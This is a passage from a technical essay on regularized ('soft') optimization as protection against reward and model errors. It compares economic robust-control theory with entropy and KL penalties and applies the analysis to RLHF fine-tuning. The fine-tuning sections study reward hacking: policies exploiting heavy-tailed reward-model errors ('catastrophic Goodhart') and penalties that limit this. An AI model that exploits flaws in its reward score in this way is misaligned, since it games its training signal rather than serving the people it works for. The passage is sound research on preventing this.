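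These agents' randomness is also more useful than noise added to a fixed plan. In a navigation task with penalized regions near the start, the maximum entropy agent moved predictably until it had passed them and then varied its route. It often got around a new L-shaped obstacle. The ordinary agent always hit the obstacle unless random noise was added to its actions, in which case it could get past but also strayed into the penalized regions.

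The theorem doesn't explain most of these results. A barrier blocks some movements that were likely in training, so the divergence is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. A change in mass has the same effect if the simulator adds no noise to the motion. The paper's description of the tasks also doesn't mention the logarithm or the next-state entropy in the training rewards. The experiments are better evidence for the practical point that an agent with several ways to do a task may still have one that works when the world changes.

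Their test of altered rewards is less informative. On four control tasks, they scored each policy on the worst-case reward r − log π, and only the maximum entropy agents did well. But the average of r − log π is the expected reward plus the policy's entropy, which is what those agents were trained to maximize, apart from the weight on entropy.

The benefit of randomness depends on the kind of change. Ashlag and colleagues trained agents on an empty grid and tested them with a large wall, with small scattered obstacles, or with the goal in a new place. For each method, they used the largest bonus that reduced performance on the original task by less than 5%. Against scattered obstacles, agents with a bonus on action entropy did slightly better than those with an added bonus for visiting many different states, and both beat agents with no bonus. Against the large wall, the state bonus was clearly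 better than either alternative. It also helped most when the goal moved, because agents trained with it covered more of the grid.

With the state bonus, the agent needs many trial runs to estimate how widely it roams. When each estimate used only four runs, the state bonus's advantage over the action bonus became uncertain. Performance on the original task hardly changed, so a designer who tested only on that task wouldn't notice the problem.

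Softness helps with a narrower kind of change in *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), which combines an entropy bonus with penalties for failure and reports that the agent stays safe under stronger action noise than it encountered in training. The agent avoids states that leave it few usable actions, such as the edge of a cliff.

Action noise is another model error that nearly passes the test in the running example. Suppose a slip swaps the agent's choice 10% of the time. Risky is then worth 1.72 and Safe 1.08, so the perturbations are 0.08 and −0.08. The coin's average stays at 1.4, and the test's sum is 1.003. The guaranteed score falls by only 0.003.

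### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of a task with many steps. It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. In a *robust MDP*, the agent knows only that the rewards r and transition probabilities P lie in some set U, and it looks for the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of min over (P, r) in U of return(π, P, r)

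Grand-Clément dates the first paper on such problems to 1973, though the field became active only in the mid-2000s. When transitions are uncertain, researchers usually assume *rectangularity*, which means that the errors in one state don't limit the possible errors in others. Derman and colleagues note that without this assumption the problem can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Problems with uncertain rewards don't need the assumption, because the return is linear in the rewards. Some policy that depends only on the current state is then optimal, and the agent can find it by linear programming if the list of possible rewards is finite.

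Robust agents sometimes randomize. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, but the agent doesn't know which. Tossing a coin guarantees an average of one half per step, while always choosing the same action could earn 0 every time. If each action can be at its worst regardless of the others, a deterministic policy is enough. The same pattern holds for errors in rewards and in transitions, so we can't tell from an agent's randomness which kind of error it guards against.

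### A penalty that also depends on values

Derman and colleagues start from a set of errors and work out which penalty matches it. If only the rewards are uncertain, the penalty in each state is the most that nature can take from the policy's expected reward there. Suppose nature can choose any reward errors whose squares sum to at most α_r². The penalty is then

α_r ‖π_s‖

where π_s is the policy in state s and ‖π_s‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. This is 1 for a deterministic policy and 0.71 for a coin toss. With α_r = 1, the agent in the running example plays Risky 84% of the time and has a guaranteed score of 0.82. Unlike the KL set, this set includes pure cuts, such as a reduction of 1 in Risky's reward alone.

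Uncertain transitions add a second term. If the errors in the transition probabilities have squares that sum to at most α_P² in each state, the total penalty is

α_r ‖π_s‖ + γ α_P ‖v‖ ‖π_s‖

where v lists the values of all the states. The second term is the conversion from model error to reward error again. An error of size α_P in the probabilities changes the expected value of the next state by at most α_P ‖v‖, so nature's power over the transitions becomes power over the rewards, in proportion to what is at stake. This is how Derman and colleagues avoid the problem that Ashlag and colleagues identify with penalties that ignore rewards.

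Assume nature can distort the odds for Risky but not for Safe. Moving Risky's chance of losing from 0.2 to 0.5 changes two probabilities by 0.3 each, an error of size 0.424. The payoffs 3 and −3 have size 4.24, and multiplying the two sizes gives 1.8, the same as the Δ from before. This penalty applies only when the agent plays Risky, whose worst-case value falls to 0. The agent therefore plays Safe every time and earns 1. The reference policy plays no role in this calculation.

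The formula can also be too cautious. If both of Risky's outcomes paid 1.8, wrong odds would do no harm, but the formula would still subtract 0.424 × 2.55 = 1.08. This happens because the set includes altered "probabilities" that don't sum to one, so the agent also guards against the total falling below one.

Derman and colleagues call an MDP with both penalties "twice regularized". Their planning method updates its value estimates until they settle, and their proof that this works requires small transition errors. For the proof to apply with 100 states and γ = 0.99, α_P has to stay below about 0.001.

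Accepting these limits makes the computation much faster. On a five-by-five grid, the penalty gave the same values for a random policy as a standard robust method that solves for the environment's worst case at every step, but it took 0.02 seconds instead of 54.8. Finding a good policy took 0.03 seconds with the penalty and about 100 with the standard method. These experiments compare computing time, so they don't show how the resulting policies perform in worlds that differ from the model.

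Learning by trial and error is harder to extend to uncertain transitions than to uncertain rewards. For uncertain rewards, Derman and colleagues derive a learning rule that needs experience only from the ordinary training world. They leave the corresponding rule for transitions to future work because the penalty and the values depend on each other.

Later work treats reward uncertainty and world-model uncertainty separately. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the set of altered rewards from a broad class of policy penalties, the opposite direction from Derman and colleagues. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes entropy and KL penalties as protection against uncertain rewards.

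To handle uncertain transitions, *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) has the agent maximize its return under the worst dynamics in a separate set, which designers often build from several learned models. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) also starts with a set of possible transitions and adds a penalty for deviating from the reference policy.

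## Inferences from Hansen and Sargent that fail for soft policies

Most of the inferences economists draw about a Hansen–Sargent agent fail for soft optimization, even though the two minimax formulas look almost the same. These inferences concern which belief would justify the agent's choices, when it would randomize, what can be learned from its behaviour, and how to choose θ from data. Some are less reliable than they seem even for Hansen and Sargent's own agents.

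### "The choice is optimal under the worst case"

Herbert Simon and Henri Theil showed that if a planner's objective is quadratic and the world responds linearly, the planner can solve the problem as though it knew the future, then replace the unknowns with its best forecasts. In *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, Hansen and Sargent (2004) show that a planner that distrusts its model can follow the same two steps, except that the forecasts come from nature's pessimistic model. For example, a consumer who distrusts a forecast of their own income saves like an ordinary consumer with a gloomier forecast.

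The cautious plan is the best plan under some belief. This is the *Bayesian rationalization* of robust choice, and it is useful because anyone can check whether that belief is absurd.

In a variant of the running example, the agent chooses a stake x, wins or loses 3x at Risky's odds, and pays a cost of x²/2. If it trusts the 80/20 odds, it stakes 1.8. With multiplier preferences and θ = 4, it stakes 0.64, and nature raises the chance of losing to 39.4%. An agent that believed the chance of losing was 39.4% would also stake 0.64, and would expect to do worse with any other stake.

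This depends on the agent being able to adjust its choice gradually. At θ = 5, an agent that must choose either Safe or Risky chooses Risky, but anyone who believed nature's model would choose Safe, because Risky's mean under that model is only 0.28.

If the agent can randomize, its policy is again a best response to nature's choice of probabilities, but this is uninformative because every other mixture of Risky and Safe is a best response too. At both θ = 4 and θ = 5, nature then sets the chance of losing at exactly one third, so Risky's mean is 1, the same as Safe's.

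A soft policy with a KL penalty is always in this position, because its adversary gives every action the same reward. Suppose a designer works out the worst-case rewards for τ = 1, which are 1.478 for both actions, and trains an ordinary maximizer on them. Since the actions tie, the maximizer might learn to play Safe every time. That policy's guaranteed score is 1 − 0.693 = 0.307, compared with 1.478 for the soft policy. It is still worth checking whether the worst-case reward is plausible, but that reward can't replace the penalty.

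The tie comes from KL in particular. Brekelmans and colleagues find that with some other divergences the best policy can give an action zero probability, and the worst-case rewards then need not tie. If we use half the chi-squared divergence, ½(Σ π²/π0 − 1), with a weight of 0.25, the best policy in the running example always plays Risky. Their formula gives worst-case rewards of 1.675 for Risky and 1.375 for Safe, so always playing Risky is also the only optimal policy for the worst-case rewards.

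### "Randomizing shows aversion to ambiguity"

Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom of uncertainty aversion, an agent can prefer a mixture of two options to either option alone, which never happens under expected utility. An agent that insists on randomizing therefore seems to doubt its probabilities.

Multiplier preferences can indeed favour a coin toss. Suppose the agent plays Risky with probability π, and nature knows π but not how the coin will land. Averaging over the coin, the agent gets 1 + 2π if Risky would win and 1 − 4π if it would lose. The mixture is worth

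V(π) = 1 − θ log(0.8 e^(−2π/θ) + 0.2 e^(4π/θ))

Setting the derivative to zero gives π = θ log 2 / 6. At θ = 4, the agent plays Risky 46% of the time, and the mixture is worth 1.195, compared with 1 for Safe alone and 0.89 for Risky alone.

As with the earlier coin toss, the agent gains from mixing because mixing lowers the stakes and leaves nature's penalty unchanged. This gain disappears under constraint preferences, because the worst odds are the same for every π and the mixture's value lies on a straight line between the values of the two acts. An agent can therefore be averse to ambiguity and have no reason to mix Safe with Risky.

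The gain also depends on when nature moves. If nature sees how the coin landed before it picks the odds, a 46% chance of Risky is worth 0.46 × 0.89 + 0.54 × 1 = 0.95, and the agent does better with Safe. Strzalecki uses a framework with the more favourable order, in which an act assigns a lottery to each state of the world, so the state comes first and the lottery's outcome second. Readers of Hansen and Sargent may not expect the order to matter, because in their linear-quadratic games the agent's rule is the same whether nature commits to its whole plan at the start or chooses afresh each period. But in those games the agent does not toss a coin, so there is no result for nature to see.

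A soft optimizer mixes whether or not there is any ambiguity:

| Alternative to Safe | Multiplier agent, θ = 4, coin hidden from nature | Soft optimizer, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky, with odds the agent distrusts | plays it 46% of the time | 69% |
| Risky, with odds the agent knows for certain | 100% | 69% |
| A sure payment of 1.8 | 100% | 69% |

Only the first row involves doubt about probabilities. The multiplier agent also stops mixing when its doubts are mild enough. It always plays Risky when θ is above 8.66, but no finite τ makes a soft optimizer always play Risky.

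The soft policy can be read as a good hedge against a wrong reward only if the adversary must choose its changes before the agent draws an action. If the adversary could wait, it would cut the reward for whichever action was drawn by the maximum of 0.693. The 69% policy would then earn 0.86 on average, while always playing Risky would earn 1.107. The soft optimizer's formula doesn't account for whether errors in the score can respond to individual actions, so the agent mixes either way.

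The proportions of the mixture are another clue. For the bets on black and red from urn B, with θ = 100 and payoffs in dollars, a multiplier agent does best with an even mixture, which it values at $50. A soft optimizer assigns the two bets equal reward, so it copies its reference policy. If the reference policy bets on black 90% of the time, so does the soft optimizer, and a multiplier agent would value that mixture at only $42.

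### "Behaviour reveals the ambiguity"

We can't infer how much an agent distrusts its model from how cautiously it acts, because an agent that fully trusts its model can act in exactly the same way. The formula −θ log E_q[e^(−u/θ)] ranks acts just as expected utility does when the utility is −e^(−u/θ), a more sharply curved function of u. In Strzalecki's example, one person values each payoff z at z and has θ = 1, while another trusts the odds completely and values z at −e^(−z). Both would pay up to 1.40 to avoid Risky, and they agree about every other gamble on the same events.

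Strzalecki points out that if an expected-utility maximizer's utility is bounded above, we can describe the same choices as multiplier preferences with any θ, provided we adjust u to match.

Engineers found the equivalence before economists did. In *risk-sensitive control*, a controller assumes its model is correct but penalizes variation in its future payoffs, by replacing the average of next period's value with the logarithm of an average of exponentials. Hansen and Sargent, who trace the argument to work by D. J. Jacobson in 1973, show that for linear-quadratic problems this controller follows the same rule as one designed to guard against a wrong model. The risk-sensitivity parameter σ, which is negative, corresponds to θ = −1/σ.

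Fear of a wrong model can increase saving just as patience does. In Hansen and Sargent's savings example, a consumer who has a discount factor of 0.9971 per period and a slight fear of misspecification saves exactly as much as one who trusts the model and has a discount factor of 0.9995. The two would still put different prices on risky assets.

Observing choices about two sources of uncertainty, one of which has known odds, can separate aversion to model uncertainty from aversion to risk. In Strzalecki's example, the first person values a bet on a roulette wheel with four winning slots in five at 1.8, because the wheel's odds are fixed, while the second still values it at −1.40. Strzalecki measures θ with Ellsberg's urns. The sure amount that a person would accept instead of a bet on the urn with known odds shows the curvature of their utility, and the lower amount they would accept for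 the unknown urn then gives θ. Someone who would accept $50 instead of a $100 bet on the known urn and $38 instead of the same bet on the unknown urn has linear utility and θ = 100. Someone who would accept $38 for either bet is averse only to risk.

Christensen (2019), in *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers*, proves that an observer can't separate the agent's baseline model from θ using asset prices and similar data, even if the observer knows the worst-case model exactly. For example, an agent with θ = 4 and a baseline chance of losing of 0.2 has the same worst-case chance, 0.53, as an agent with θ = 8 and a baseline chance of 0.35. If both already hold Risky and have linear utility, both would pay 53 cents for a small claim worth a dollar if Risky loses. An observer who sees that price can't tell whether the agent strongly doubts an optimistic model or mildly doubts a pessimistic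 one.

With richer choice data, an observer can separate an agent's doubt about each model from its doubt about how to weight the models. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (Hashidate, 2026) studies an agent with one penalty for distorting each model on a list and another for distorting the weights on the list. To a close approximation, the agent's caution towards an act is a mix of the two penalties, and the second counts for more when disagreement among the models accounts for more of the act's variance. For Risky with the three models used earlier, disagreement accounts for 0.24 of a total variance of 5.76, or about 4%. An observer therefore learns mostly about the first penalty from choices about Risky, and needs acts on which the models disagree more to learn the second.

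For soft policies, the corresponding problem is more basic. The odds of playing Risky are

π(Risky)/π(Safe) = [π0(Risky)/π0(Safe)] × e^((r(Risky) − r(Safe))/τ)

An observer who sees only the left-hand side has one number and several unknowns. Each row below gives an agent that plays Risky 69% of the time:

| Reward of Risky minus reward of Safe | τ | Reference chance of Risky | Adversary's worst change to Risky |
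|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.50 | cuts it by 0.32 |
| 3.2 | 4 | 0.50 | cuts it by 1.29 |
| 0 | any | 0.69 | none |
| −0.8 | 1 | 0.83 | raises it by 0.19 |

The last agent rates Risky as the worse action and plays it mainly because the reference policy does. Its adversary makes Risky look better because the agent plays it less often than the reference policy does.

An experimenter can learn τ by adding known bonuses to the reward. A bonus of 1 for Safe lowers the first agent's chance of playing Risky to 45%, but the second's only to 63%. But the first and fourth agents respond identically to every such bonus, because the reward and the reference policy affect the odds only through the sum r(a) + τ log π0(a). To tell these two agents apart, the experimenter would have to change the reference policy while keeping the reward fixed.

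A designer who built the agent knows all three quantities and can skip the experiment. But τ doesn't measure anyone's doubt about the reward. The designer may have chosen it to save computation, encourage exploration or keep the agent's behaviour familiar, and the policy would be the same in each case.

### "The robust set is a fact about the agent"

This inference holds fairly well for Hansen and Sargent's agents. Strzalecki proves that if an observer sees an agent's choices under both known and unknown odds, only one baseline model q fits the agent's preferences. Those choices also fix utility and θ, apart from the choice of units, so doubling every utility doubles θ. The penalty that nature faces for each alternative model therefore describes the agent's preferences.

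For a soft optimizer it fails, because an entropy bonus and a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy give the same behaviour but different robust sets. The constant that separates the two objectives is τ log n for n actions, and the duality applies to the whole objective, including the constant. At τ = 1 the adversaries look like this:

| | Worst-case reward for Risky (scored 1.8) | Worst-case reward for Safe (scored 1) | Guaranteed score |
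|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, uniform reference | 1.478, a cut of 0.32 | 1.478, a raise of 0.48 | 1.478 |
| Entropy bonus | 2.171, a raise of 0.37 | 2.171, a raise of 1.17 | 2.171 |

Brekelmans and colleagues prove that with an entropy bonus, the worst-case change never lowers any reward. The change subtracts τ log π(a) from the reward for action a, and the logarithm of a probability is never positive. They therefore recommend analysing the bonus as a KL penalty.

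The guarantees from the entropy bonus and the KL penalty don't conflict. Adding 0.693 to both rewards in every member of the KL set gives the entropy set. It also raises what any policy earns by 0.693, which is exactly the difference between the two guaranteed scores. The bonus and the penalty therefore give the same theorem, stated with scores that differ by a constant. With 1,000 actions, that constant would be 6.9τ.

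We could shift the set by any other amount and shift the guaranteed score to match, so a robust set means little unless the guaranteed score is reported with it. The variational preferences of Maccheroni and colleagues remove this freedom by convention, requiring nature's penalty to have a minimum of zero. The KL version follows a similar convention, setting both the adversary's penalty and its slack to zero when it changes nothing.

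The two objectives match only while the list of actions stays the same. If the designer splits Safe into two actions, Safe with the left hand and Safe with the right, an agent with an entropy bonus plays Risky 53% of the time instead of 69%. With a KL penalty whose reference policy still gives Safe a total probability of one half, it still plays Risky 69% of the time. Entropy depends on how finely the designer divides the actions, which has nothing to do with how far to trust the reward.

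### "Detectability can set the weight, and data will shrink the doubt"

Choosing θ by introspection is hard, so economists often use *detection-error probabilities*, a heuristic that Strzalecki credits to Anderson, Hansen and Sargent. The idea is that an agent should worry only about models that its data can't rule out. For a given θ, a hypothetical statistician sees a sample as large as the agent's and has to decide whether it came from the baseline model or nature's worst-case model, picking whichever makes the sample more likely. The detection-error probability is the probability that the statistician picks the wrong model, if each is equally likely to be true. It is one half when the models are indistinguishable and approaches zero when they are easy to tell apart. The analyst then chooses the smallest θ that keeps this probability above some threshold, such as 10%.

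At θ = 4, nature raises Risky's chance of losing from 0.2 to 0.53. After ten trials of Risky, the statistician should pick the worst-case model if there were four or more losses. This rule is wrong 12% of the time if the true chance is 0.2 and 13% of the time if it is 0.53. The detection-error probability is about one in eight, so the worst case at θ = 4 deserves some attention.

With 50 trials, the error in telling the same two models apart falls below 1%. To bring it back to about one in eight, the analyst has to raise θ to 8, where the worst-case chance of losing is only 0.35. If the agent must choose one action outright, it picks Safe at θ = 4 and Risky, now worth 1.39, at θ = 8, so more data make it bolder, as they should.

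This doesn't happen automatically as data arrive, because θ stays fixed until someone recalibrates it. Learning does automatically reduce doubt about which model on the agent's list is true. Hashidate notes that if the agent learns this, its value for an act approaches ordinary expected utility, and the penalty on the weights drops out. In the earlier example with β = −1, Risky was worth 1.68 to an agent unsure which of three models was right, and the value rises to 1.8 if a long record points to the middle one. But if the agent also fears that every listed model is wrong, with a penalty of 5 for that fear, Risky is still worth only 1.09 after the agent has settled on the middle model.

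The same method cannot be used to choose τ. The baseline is the score, 1.8 for Risky and 1 for Safe, and the alternative is the worst-case reward, 1.478 for both. Both hypotheses use the same odds, so they give every possible record of Risky's wins and losses the same probability, and the detection-error probability is one half however many trials the statistician observes. Every τ therefore passes the test, and more data of this kind does not reduce the uncertainty about the reward.

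The test needs observations that bear on the reward itself, such as a careful audit of what Risky's outcomes are really worth to the people the agent serves. Suppose each audit measures Risky's true average reward with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. After 50 audits the results are:

| τ | Worst-case cut to Risky | Detection-error probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 28% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 13% |
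| 4 | 0.38 | 9% |
| Without limit | 0.40 | 8% |

The audits make the method barely workable. As τ grows, the soft policy approaches the coin and the worst-case cut levels off at 0.40, the gap between Risky's score and the coin's average, so the error probability can't fall below 8%. With 30 audits it never falls below 13%, and a threshold of 10% would again allow any τ. Lowering θ, by contrast, eventually gives a worst-case model in which Risky loses every time, which a single win would refute.

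Evidence about the reward, such as an audit, is better used to correct the score first, leaving τ to handle the remaining uncertainty. Suppose audits show that the score overstates the reward for playing Risky by 1.2. If the designer responds by raising τ from 1 to 4, the agent still plays Risky 55% of the time, and its true reward averages 0.78. If the designer instead corrects the score and leaves τ at 1, the agent plays Risky 40% of the time, and its true reward averages 0.84.

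### What does carry over

Both formulas are exact minimax identities, and their guarantees hold whatever the designer's reason for adding the penalty. A designer who adds a KL penalty only to save computation gets the same protection against altered rewards as one who adds it because they distrust the score.

The same is true in economics. Suppose a person fully trusts the 80/20 odds and values each payoff z at −e^(−z/5). That person chooses Risky over Safe, as a multiplier agent with θ = 5 would. If the odds are really 60/40, the multiplier agent's guarantee implies a mean payoff of at least 0.57, and the same bound holds for the person who never doubted the odds.

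## Judging robustness claims about language-model fine-tuning

Language models are probably the most widely used soft optimizers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a *reward model* learns from their choices how to score any response. RLHF then trains the language model to earn high scores, usually with a KL penalty that keeps it near an earlier version of itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the same KL-regularized objective as before, but treats each response y as an action and averages over prompts. The textbook's reason for the penalty is that a model trained on the learned score alone may exploit the score's errors. This is a robustness claim, and judging it requires knowing which errors it covers.

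### One prompt, one response

Fine-tuning maximizes the objective over the model's distribution of responses, and the penalty restrains that distribution, so the dual adversary changes the reward model's scores. For each prompt, the changes Δ must satisfy the same exponential limit as before. Fine-tuning doesn't control which prompts users send, and the penalty gives no protection if they ask harder questions than the training set contains.

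Many implementations compute the penalty one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This doesn't change the classification, because the log ratios of the tokens add up to the log ratio of the whole response. But small changes accumulate. If the new model makes each of 100 tokens 1.1 times as likely, the whole response becomes about 13,800 times as likely, and its log ratio is 9.5.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) point out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the transitions in language-model fine-tuning are deterministic. Each step appends the chosen token to the text, and the reward depends only on the finished text. An adversary that distorts beliefs about transitions therefore has no uncertainty to exploit.

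The real consequences of a response can still be uncertain. If someone asks whether two medicines are safe together, the outcome depends on pharmacology, but training never simulates the patient, so the score has to account for everything that happens after the response. If the people who compared the responses shared a misconception about the drugs, the result is a reward error, and the guarantee covers that error only if it lies in the robust set. An error that overrates some responses and underrates none is never in that set.

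### Tool use brings the environment back

Suppose the model can also run commands and read the results. A trajectory then contains the model's tokens and the computer's replies. When we compare the trajectory's probability under π and under π0, the replies' probabilities cancel because they are the same in both. Only the model's tokens contribute to the penalty, so it doesn't measure how far the training environment differs from the real one.

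Safe might mean asking the user before running a script, and Risky might mean running it immediately. If the script fails 20% of the time in the training sandbox but 40% of the time on real machines, the soft policy is based on the wrong failure rate, and the reward guarantee doesn't cover that error at any τ.

Long tasks cause a further problem even when the training environment is accurate. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a policy to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, using a score that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. At each step the policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy, but the patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the action probabilities barely increased, while a penalty on the visitation distribution rose because the patients were now in states the reference policy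 rarely reached.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that answers once. They expect the penalties to differ for models that use tools or hold long conversations, but they didn't test such models. Switching to a visitation penalty would still not protect against errors in the model of the environment.

### When reward errors have a heavy tail

For an error outside the robust set, the guaranteed score drops by τ log E_π0[e^(Δ/τ)]. The drop is always finite in the two-action example, but with a huge number of possible responses it may be infinite, or too large for the guarantee to be useful.

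A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at). If Δ, the amount by which the score overstates the true reward, is heavy-tailed under π0, then the average of e^(Δ/τ) is infinite at every τ, and the guarantee is vacuous however strong the penalty is.

For any heavy-tailed score distribution with a finite mean, Kwa and colleagues construct policies whose average score is as high as you like and whose KL divergence from π0 is as small as you like, so a tighter bound would not solve the problem. They raise the total probability of all responses scoring above some threshold t to c/t, which adds roughly c to the average score. The divergence is about c/t times the log of the factor by which that probability increased, and with a heavy tail it goes to zero as t grows.

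For example, suppose the overstatement exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1:

| Responses overstated by more than | Probability under π0 | Probability under the new policy | Rise in average overstatement | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |

If the overstatement instead had an exponential distribution with mean 1, the same rise would require a divergence of at least 12.2. Kwa and colleagues call it *catastrophic Goodhart* when the score grows without limit while the true reward stays no better than the reference policy's. The name comes from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

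Kwa and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. But independence is a strong assumption. In one of their examples where it fails, the true reward V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score has an error of variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and no error otherwise. The highest scores then come mostly from errors. They say V approaches 0 under strong optimization. I don't use that figure, because the tilt towards high scores pushes V to 1, the top of that interval, but V stops improving in either case.

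A light tail doesn't guarantee that the average of e^(Δ/τ) is finite at a particular τ. For the exponential error with mean 1, it is finite only when τ is above 1.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 random token sequences, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores mostly looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences that the larger model overrated. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.026 in average score. These results are reassuring about those two models, but sampling can't rule out rarer and larger errors.

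Errors can do harm without being extreme. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares scores that reverse the ranking of the best responses with scores that reverse the ranking of the worst. When the best responses are misranked, performance can look acceptable at a small divergence, but the win rate collapses as it grows.

One remedy is to clip the scores to a range of fixed width R. The soft policy then can't make any response more than e^(R/τ) times as likely as π0 does, which limits the harm from rare bad responses. With R = 1 and τ = 0.1, however, that factor is about 22,000. Clipping can also introduce errors, and Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would ignore the size of very large gains and losses.

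### Chi-squared penalties

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty grows too slowly when a response becomes much more likely than it was under π0. They add a chi-squared penalty, ½(Σ π²/π0 − 1), which grows with the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm. The largest possible ratio then falls from e^(R/τ) to 1 + R/τ, or from 22,000 to 11 in the case above.

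The chi-squared divergence suits learned rewards because of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

Σ π(y) Δ(y) ≤ √(Σ π(y)²/π0(y)) × √(Σ π0(y) Δ(y)²)

The left side is the average overstatement under the new policy. The first factor on the right depends only on the policy, and a chi-squared penalty keeps it small. The second factor is the typical size of the reward error on the reference policy's responses. Developers can estimate it by checking a sample of those responses, and more training data usually reduces it.

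This robust set includes errors that only overstate reward. In the running example, the error overstates Risky's reward by 1.2, so its root mean square under the coin is 0.85. The policy that plays Risky 69% of the time can lose at most 0.91 from an error of that size, so it earns at least 0.64, and in fact it earns 0.72. The bound also holds for some heavy-tailed errors, since it needs only the average of Δ² to be finite. For the error that exceeds t with probability 1/t³, that average is 3.

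In the earlier case, one of a million actions exploits a flaw and scores 20. With τ = 1, the KL-penalized agent picked the exploit 99.8% of the time. With a chi-squared penalty of the same weight, the exploit is only 21 times as likely as under the reference policy, so the agent picks it about once in 48,000 choices.

Huang and colleagues apply the idea to *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. The reward that a soft policy optimizes equals τ log(π/π0), up to a constant for each prompt, so DPO trains the policy to make this implied reward higher for the responses people preferred. Their variant, χPO, is a one-line change that replaces log z with z + log z, where z is the ratio π/π0.

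They illustrate the benefit with an example of four actions. The reference policy takes an action worth 0.5 half the time. Two rare actions have probability 0.005 each, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and the remaining action is worth 0. If the training data contain neither rare action, the learned reward may swap their values. In that case, at τ = 0.05, the KL-penalized policy takes the worthless rare action 99.5% of the time and earns 0.002 on average, far below the reference policy's 0.255. The policy with the mixed penalty takes that action only 5% of the time and earns 0.47.

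In their experiment, they trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline. The win rates, averaged over three runs, were:

| Penalty weight | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
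| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The methods perform about equally at the standard setting (first row). χPO better tolerates a weak penalty and long training, which matters when nobody knows the right settings in advance.

Laidlaw and colleagues also favour chi-squared, but their language-model results for chi-squared and KL are closer. They used a small reward model as the score and a larger one as the true reward. With the best weight for each penalty, the median true reward was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, against 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 with no penalty. The gap of 0.13 between the penalties is small, given that the KL result varied by 0.27 between runs. The choice of penalty mattered much more in the insulin task, where a KL penalty on actions gave −73.4 (in thousands), slightly worse than the reference policy's −72.6, and a chi-squared penalty on visits gave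 −47.6.

### Heavier tails and higher orders

Recent work extends the idea to a whole family of penalties. The *Rényi divergence* of order α is

log[Σ π0(y) (π(y)/π0(y))^α] / (α − 1)

It approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. Order 2 is a function of the chi-squared divergence, and as α grows without limit it becomes the log of the largest probability ratio, the quantity that a quantilizer caps. Penalties of higher order can tolerate heavier tails in the error:

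| Penalty | Average under π0 that must be finite |
|---|---|
| KL | e^(Δ/τ) |
| Order 2 (chi-squared) | Δ² |
| Cap on the largest ratio | the absolute value of Δ |

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that any order above 1 limits how far the score can inflate for a class of heavy-tailed rewards where KL sets no limit. The class excludes power laws such as 1/t³, but Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz, gives a limit for those when the averages in the table are finite.

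They tested the idea by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on scores from a small reward model, with a stronger reward model as the judge. Since ordinary reward models appeared light-tailed, they made the tails heavy by raising the scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. With the KL penalty, the judge's score rose at first and then collapsed as the model moved away from π0. With penalties of orders 2 to 10, it typically rose and then levelled off. The pattern was similar when they trained a model to find nonsensical text that a reward model overrates. In that experiment, the heavy tails arose without any transformation.

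The comparison somewhat favours the higher orders. Zhang and colleagues gave every penalty a weight of 1, and the Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the higher orders also penalized the model more. A larger weight on KL might have prevented some of the collapse.

They also study *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n responses from π0 and returns the one with the highest score. No response becomes more than n times as likely as it is under π0, so the average of any non-negative hidden cost is at most n times its average under π0. A 1/n-quantilizer has the same bound.

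### What other "robust" methods protect

Many methods for fine-tuning language models put an explicit adversary in the objective, and the adversaries change different things.

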